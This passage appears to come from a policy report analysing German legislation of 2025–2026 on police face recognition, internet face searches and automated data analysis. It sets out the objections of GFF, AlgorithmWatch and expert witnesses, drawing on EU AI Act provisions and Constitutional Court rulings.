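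AlgorithmWatch asked Dirk Lewandowski of the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences whether the police could avoid the database. His study of September 2025 is an analysis of possible designs, without an experiment. He assumed that an authority has a photo of a person and a template made from it, and left voices aside. He counted any structured, searchable collection as a database, even a temporary one. According to the Deutscher Bundestag paper, he examined four ways around it:

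- **A live search of the whole web** would take months or years. The web would change in the meantime, and many websites would block the crawler.
- **A search of selected websites** would miss most pictures, and a single large platform can still hold billions.
- **Official interfaces of the platforms** exist only for some services, and their operators restrict access.
- **Ordinary image search engines** find pictures by text or general visual similarity, so they are very unlikely to return other pictures of the same face.

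Lewandowski concluded that the police could not feasibly search the internet for faces without a database. The research service consulted three more experts, who agreed. They added that the data might be stored in another form, such as the weights of a neural network, or by another company, but that this would only move the database elsewhere.

His standard was the speed and coverage that people expect from a web search. The research service objected that detectives may be content with less. For example, a slow search of a sports club's pages could be useful if they already know that a suspect belongs to the club. The objection is reasonable, but the service had asked no police experts and did not dispute the main finding. It also does little to support the ministry's plan to search the internet at large for people about whom the police may know nothing.

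### Whether the database would be illegal

Lewandowski inferred that a national law would breach EU law if the comparison required a database. The research service thought this conclusion was too sweeping. The scraping ban applies only if someone builds a facial recognition database, fills it by untargeted scraping and uses an AI system to do so.

The service considered the first condition met, since the European Commission's guidelines count even temporary databases. Whether the second is met depends on the design. The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as it can. If the police built a new database for each case and limited it to a specific group of people, the scraping would be targeted and therefore outside the ban, but the service doubted that this was feasible. National security did not exempt the drafts from the ban either, because they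 went well beyond terrorism.

The third condition is the most contentious. An ordinary crawler follows fixed rules and is not AI, and older methods can extract facial features without AI. The research service concluded that the AI Act would not stop the police if they used only such software. It found the drafts too vague to tell whether they would, because the reasons mentioned AI but the provisions mentioned only an "automated application".

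This loophole is narrower than it seems. The service itself says that a collection of photographs becomes a facial recognition database only once the pictures have been processed for biometric comparison, so the police would have to avoid AI when making the templates as well as when downloading the pictures. GFF considers a biometric comparison without AI far-fetched, and the coalition agreement expressly mentions AI. The critics are therefore probably right about any system the police would actually want to use, but the Court of Justice of the EU has not yet ruled on the question. Data protection law and the constitution apply in either case.

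### Police laws in the states

The federal ban GFF wanted would not have covered the states' own laws on preventing danger. Hesse went furthest with live identification. In July 2025 its police began using live face recognition on cameras in the district around Frankfurt's main station. GFF had won a case over Hesse's police law at the Federal Constitutional Court in 2023, but it concerned the automated analysis of police data, not face recognition.

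In Berlin, the governing CDU and SPD proposed a police law reform that would let police search the internet for faces and voices, and again cited the Klette case. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der Fraktion der CDU und der Fraktion der SPD* (28 September 2025), GFF's lawyer David Werdermann criticised the bill for not ruling out a permanent database of faces or the use of commercial ones. The bill required service providers to be based in the EU or an associated Schengen state, which excluded PimEyes but not other companies. It also lacked a duty to delete data after a search, which the Bundestag had written into § 15b.

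Werdermann considered the search a serious intrusion even without a permanent database, because the police could also use pictures that people never agreed to publish, such as press photos of a demonstration. The bill allowed searches only if there was a danger to important legal interests or a threat of certain serious crimes. But its wording did not limit searches to the person who posed the danger, so the police might also look for that person's contacts.

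Berlin also wanted software to analyse video from public events, vulnerable buildings and high-crime areas for suspicious patterns of behaviour. Even a complete ban on remote biometric identification would not prohibit such software, because it need not identify anyone. Werdermann feared that it would flag people who behave unusually in public, such as homeless people or people with physical disabilities. He found that the plan set no higher threshold for this analysis than for ordinary video surveillance, did not exclude self-learning AI and contained no rules against discrimination. He welcomed plans for the data protection commissioner and parliament to check the use of a separate power to analyse police data, but wanted these checks to be more frequent and more precisely defined. Berlin's parliament passed the reform in December 2025.

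## New police powers and GFF's objections in 2026

In 2026 the Bundestag considered three sets of legislation affecting how German authorities may use biometric identification. It passed an act implementing the AI Act, which could have included a national ban. It debated a package of bills on biometric internet searches and the automated analysis of police data. It also reformed the Federal Police Act, which governs the police responsible for borders, railways and airports. The reform allows live face recognition at stations and other places in special situations of danger.

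### The act implementing the AI Act

The implementing act mainly settles which German authorities enforce the EU rules. The Gewerkschaft der Polizei (GdP, 2026), Germany's largest police union with over 210,000 members, commented on the draft in January. It considered the AI Act's risk-based approach appropriate and asked the government not to add restrictions in national law. The union was discussing AI in general and did not mention face recognition. It also wanted a human to make the final decision on every police measure, and asked for "very high hurdles" before AI systems process police employees' personal data.

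AlgorithmWatch took the opposite position before the Bundestag's digital committee in March. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, Pia Sombetzki (2026) called for a ban on remote biometric identification systems. Like GFF in 2024, she argued that the police had no legal basis for using them and kept stretching other powers. She also criticised the bill for not spelling out the existing prohibitions. However, the recommendations at the top of her paper dealt with supervision, a public register of the AI systems that authorities use, and an advisory board, and did not include the ban.

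According to Sombetzki, nobody could effectively enforce the existing bans because Germany had not yet set up the necessary authority. The bill put police AI under the supervision of a chamber made up of the president and two vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. Sombetzki preferred the data protection authorities, which are more independent of the government, while GdP wanted to keep AI supervision separate from data protection. Sombetzki also noted that the number of planned posts had fallen from 99.7 to 33.2 since an earlier draft.

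On 17 March, the opposition party Die Linke tabled a motion for a ban, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026). The party asked the government to use the national leeway in Articles 5(5) and 26(10) and draft a law against remote biometric identification in public space. The law would also have covered emotion recognition and systems that categorise people by their bodily traits, neither of which GFF's 2024 draft mentioned. The party also asked the government to seek an EU-wide moratorium and to examine how it could stop services such as PimEyes.

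The motion objected to internet searches, among other practices, but its demand covered only "public space", so a law with that wording might have left the same gap as GFF's draft. The motion also overstated one weakness of the AI Act by saying that police may identify someone live on the mere suspicion of a crime, without mentioning that this applies only to certain serious offences.

The Bundestag's digital committee reported on the motion on 10 June in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The implementing act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July. The cabinet's version had contained no limits on remote biometric identification, as Vogtschmidt and her colleagues complained. The Bundestag is very unlikely to have added a complete ban, because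 two months later it voted to let the Federal Police use live face recognition.

### Searches for people who are not suspects

The package on internet searches began with drafts from the Interior and Justice Ministries. The Interior Ministry wanted new powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police, and changes to the migration office's existing power. The Justice Ministry proposed a new § 98d of the Code of Criminal Procedure for criminal investigations generally. GFF responded on 2 April with two opinions, one on each ministry's proposals. It considered all the drafts largely unconstitutional and asked the ministries to drop the powers, but also listed the minimum changes it thought necessary if they did not.

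GFF's main objection was again the number of people a search affects. If the police look for a robber and the software also checks photos from a demonstration, the search interferes with the demonstrators' rights too, even if it finds no match.

GFF argues that this is made worse by people's limited control over which pictures of them appear online. It adds that photos of demonstrations, party events or religious services can reveal political or religious beliefs, and that dating sites and pictures published without consent can expose a person's intimate life. The drafts also treated content as publicly accessible even if users must register or pay to see it, as on many social networks.

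The drafts also allowed the police to deliberately search for people who were not suspects. The Justice Ministry's draft included witnesses. The Interior Ministry's drafts also covered people who had given the police tips, and others who were not responsible for any danger. Even a search with a harmless purpose, such as finding a passer-by who saw a murder, means that the police secretly look through the online traces of someone who has done nothing wrong. GFF wanted to remove these groups from the drafts and to protect people with professional duties of confidentiality, whom the drafts did not consistently exempt.

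GFF acknowledged that the drafts set some limits, excluding live data from the internet and requiring the police to delete the collected data after a search. The Interior Ministry also excluded material from bugged homes and hacked devices, but not from tapped phone calls.

The table compares the main safeguards in the drafts with those GFF considered the minimum.

| | Interior Ministry's drafts | Justice Ministry's draft | GFF's minimum |
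|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a search | Court, but only if a body outside the EU carries it out | Usually the prosecutor | Court in every case |
| Notice to the person | No duty | Duty to notify | Duty to notify |
| Special protection for intimate information | None | None | Required |
| Private providers outside the EU | Possible under conditions | Possible through international legal assistance or the BKA | Excluded |

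GFF also wanted regular checks by the data protection authorities and a government regulation on the technical procedure, issued only with the federal commissioner's agreement. For criminal cases, it asked for a rule barring courts from using the results of unlawful searches or any evidence that investigators find because of them. Its draft ban of 2024 had similarly aimed to stop investigators from using a forbidden match as a lead.

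The Interior Ministry wanted to remove safeguards that the Bundestag had written into § 15b of the Asylum Act in 2024. The migration office would no longer have had to inform asylum seekers before a search or protect intimate information, and it could have used private providers. GFF asked for the whole power to be abolished, because it considered even the existing version disproportionate.

### Which crimes are serious enough

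Under both ministries' drafts, investigators could search the internet for an offence "of considerable significance", in particular one on the list in § 100a of the Code of Criminal Procedure. GFF argued that a secret measure with such a wide reach is permissible only for particularly serious crimes. It relied mainly on a Constitutional Court decision of 24 June 2025 about police spyware, and found three faults:

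- An offence of considerable significance is less grave than a particularly serious one.
- The words "in particular" leave the list open, although the court requires lawmakers to name the offences conclusively.
- The court had found that many offences on the § 100a list are not particularly serious.

For investigations under the Code, GFF therefore wanted the law to refer only to the stricter list in § 100b. The counter-terrorism bill that the Bundesrat rejected in October 2024 had used that list for the BKA's main search power and had required a court order. The 2026 drafts dropped both safeguards, which made them weaker on these points than the 2024 bill, which GFF had also opposed.

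The spyware decision alone does not settle the matter, because the court has not ruled on face searches. A government could argue that comparing public pictures is less intrusive than reading someone's messages. GFF answers that spyware targets particular devices, while a face search can affect anyone with a picture online. If the court accepts that both are very serious intrusions, the drafts' open clause is hard to defend.

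GFF raised similar objections to searches intended to prevent danger. The BKA could search whenever there was any danger to a person under its protection or to that person's valuable property. GFF cited another decision of June 2025, in which the court accepted protecting property as a sufficient reason only in narrow cases, such as essential infrastructure. The Federal Police could search in connection with "life-threatening" people smuggling, but the draft did not specify which offences this covered.

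Some provisions also let the authorities act because a person's behaviour suggested a future crime, before it was clear what that crime would be. According to GFF, the court allowed this in 2016 only for terrorist offences.

### PimEyes and providers abroad

The duty to delete data created a practical problem for the ministries because, as the study for AlgorithmWatch had found, the police can hardly search the whole internet for a face without a permanent database. GFF thought the police could do little more than compare faces with sources such as public Facebook groups or channels, and that this would be only a modest benefit to investigators.

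GFF therefore suspected that the authorities would turn to companies with existing databases. Since the drafts counted paid content as publicly accessible, they could cover PimEyes or Clearview AI. GFF repeated its 2024 argument that the state may not use services that break the scraping ban and data protection law. It noted that Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner had opened proceedings for a fine against PimEyes in 2022.

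The Interior Ministry's drafts also required police outsourcing a search to turn first to public or private bodies in Germany or another EU country. If these could not do the search, or could do it only with disproportionate effort, the police could use a body outside the EU where necessary to protect national security. GFF expected this last resort to become the norm, because every provider in the EU is subject to the same rules as the police. It also criticised "national security" as too vague, since German security law does not otherwise use the term.

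GFF argued that the German state may not escape its own constitutional limits by using someone else's data, even if a foreign company built its database legally under its own country's law. It cited the Constitutional Court's 2020 judgment on the BND's surveillance abroad, from GFF's own case, in which the court warned against such circumvention through cooperation with foreign intelligence services. The principle fits, but the judgment did not concern buying a search from a company.

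GFF called the powers both barely useful and a potential tool of mass surveillance. The two objections concern different ways of applying the law. Searching a few Facebook groups has limited benefit and is a limited intrusion. The police could also send a photo to a company that has collected billions of faces. That search may well succeed, but it relies on the kind of database that EU law is meant to prevent.

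### Limits on data analysis

The package would also let the authorities connect data from separate investigations and databases and analyse it automatically. GFF had more court experience with this kind of analysis. Its litigation led to the 2023 judgment on police laws in Hesse and Hamburg, in which the Constitutional Court made the legal requirements depend on the data and the method. The more data the software combines and the more complex its methods, the more serious the intrusion and the higher the threshold for using it. Self-learning systems add to the intrusion.

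GFF applied this test to the drafts. The BKA and the Federal Police could analyse all the data they may access for their work, including data from intelligence services and data about people not under suspicion. The Justice Ministry's draft did list the permitted sources, which GFF welcomed, but these sources included large amounts of data on witnesses, victims and people who had reported crimes. None of the drafts excluded biometric data or AI.

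GFF argued that the law should allow only simple automated comparisons and pure searches. An officer could, for example, enter a phone number and see every file that contains it. The software would not be allowed to assess the facts of a case, compile personality profiles or use AI to predict who might commit a crime. If lawmakers insisted on a power to use automated analysis, GFF wanted a simpler tool and a higher threshold, with the § 100b list as the standard for crimes.

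It also asked for independent checks at least every two years and for access to the software's source code before the police use it. It wanted to exclude providers from outside Europe, which would rule out the American company Palantir. The government said it had not decided which software to buy, and the justice minister had spoken out against licensing Palantir's. The union GdP took a partly similar position in January. It accepted dependence on a single manufacturer only as a temporary solution and preferred software that the police develop themselves.

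The Interior Ministry's drafts also allowed the BKA and the Federal Police to use real personal data to develop and train software, including biometric identification systems, and to pass the data to private companies in the EU. This might have legalised transfers like the one Matthias Marx had criticised in 2024, in which police photographs went to a Fraunhofer institute. GFF wanted to forbid passing personal data to third parties for developing and training software, and warned that developers can hardly remove a person's data from a trained model.

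Neither April opinion asked for a general statutory ban on remote biometric identification. GFF was commenting on particular drafts, so it had not necessarily dropped the demand. But AlgorithmWatch and Die Linke argued for a ban that spring, while GFF concentrated on stopping or narrowing the new powers.

### The security authorities' reply

The coalition presented its bills at the end of April, and the interior committee heard eight experts on 21 September. According to Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026), a report for netzpolitik.org, almost all the experts except the police representatives wanted changes, and some wanted the Bundestag to drop the powers altogether. The Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) reported views ranging from approval to complete rejection.

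Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, called the powers up to date and welcomed wording that did not commit the police to a particular technology. She presented the use of services such as PimEyes as a benefit of the bill, because the authorities would not have to collect and store public pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. In April, GFF had only suspected that the ministries wanted to allow the use of such services.

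The wording of the scraping ban gives her argument some support, because a police officer who uploads one photo to an existing service could claim not to be building or expanding a database. But Köver objected that the providers break the AI Act by collecting the pictures. Even if the officer did not directly violate the scraping ban, GFF's constitutional objection would remain. Link's solution also fits badly with GdP's January request that security authorities use AI in line with European independence and sovereignty.

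Alexander Poitz, GdP's deputy chair, defended the bill on other grounds, saying that it distinguished clearly between public data and protected private communication, and that authorities could retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason and under certain conditions. This is a fair answer to the fear that the police would constantly scan everyone's pictures without cause, but a weaker one to GFF's point about photos that other people publish without consent. Such a photo may be public even though the person in it wanted to keep it private.

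Sombetzki told the committee that the duties to delete data would achieve nothing, because a face search needs a database that already contains people's faces. Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, rejected the government's use of earlier rulings on video surveillance and number-plate checks. In his view, a face search involves data that deserves more protection, and the bill's thresholds and procedural safeguards were insufficient. He was even more critical of automated data analysis, which he thought was probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had had to decide on in 25 years.

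The police representatives mainly argued that the powers were modern and legally limited. In April, GFF had asked for evidence that the powers would make police work more effective, and said there were no reliable figures on the success of data analysis even though Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia had used it for years. The Klette case shows that a face search can find a person the police have missed for decades, but not how often this would happen or how many people the police would wrongly pursue.

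### Live recognition by the Federal Police

The Federal Police Act reform was a separate bill, although the internet package would also amend that act. Earlier attempts at reform had failed in the Bundesrat in 2021 and when the coalition collapsed in 2024, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. The Bundestag voted on the new bill on 10 July 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über erweiterte Befugnisse für die Bundespolizei*).

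The bill needed a "chancellor's majority", the votes of more than half of all members of the Bundestag, including absent ones. In July it missed this majority because of a mishap in the vote. The Bundestag therefore voted again on 25 September, by roll call and without a debate, according to Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026) reports that the bill reached the required majority this time. The Bundesrat also consented, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

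The Bundestag passed the kind of law that EDRi had advised campaigners to prevent. EDRi gave that advice because live identification by the police stays illegal without such a law. Even GFF's draft ban might not have stopped the Bundestag, which could have overridden it with a more specific statute.

A "special situation of danger" does not automatically meet the conditions in Article 5 of the AI Act. A risk of vandalism at a station would not be enough, because vandalism does not threaten life or physical safety. The police also could not identify everyone on a platform just because the situation is tense, since they may look only for specific people.

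The reform's other aims do not widen these exceptions. ntv described the new powers as a way to fight extremism and people smuggling, and to stop people who must leave Germany from going into hiding. The AI Act's list of offences includes human trafficking but not people smuggling as such. The Federal Police could use live recognition if smugglers put lives at immediate risk, for example by locking people in an airless lorry, but not simply to catch smugglers. They also could not use it to find someone merely because that person has to leave the country.
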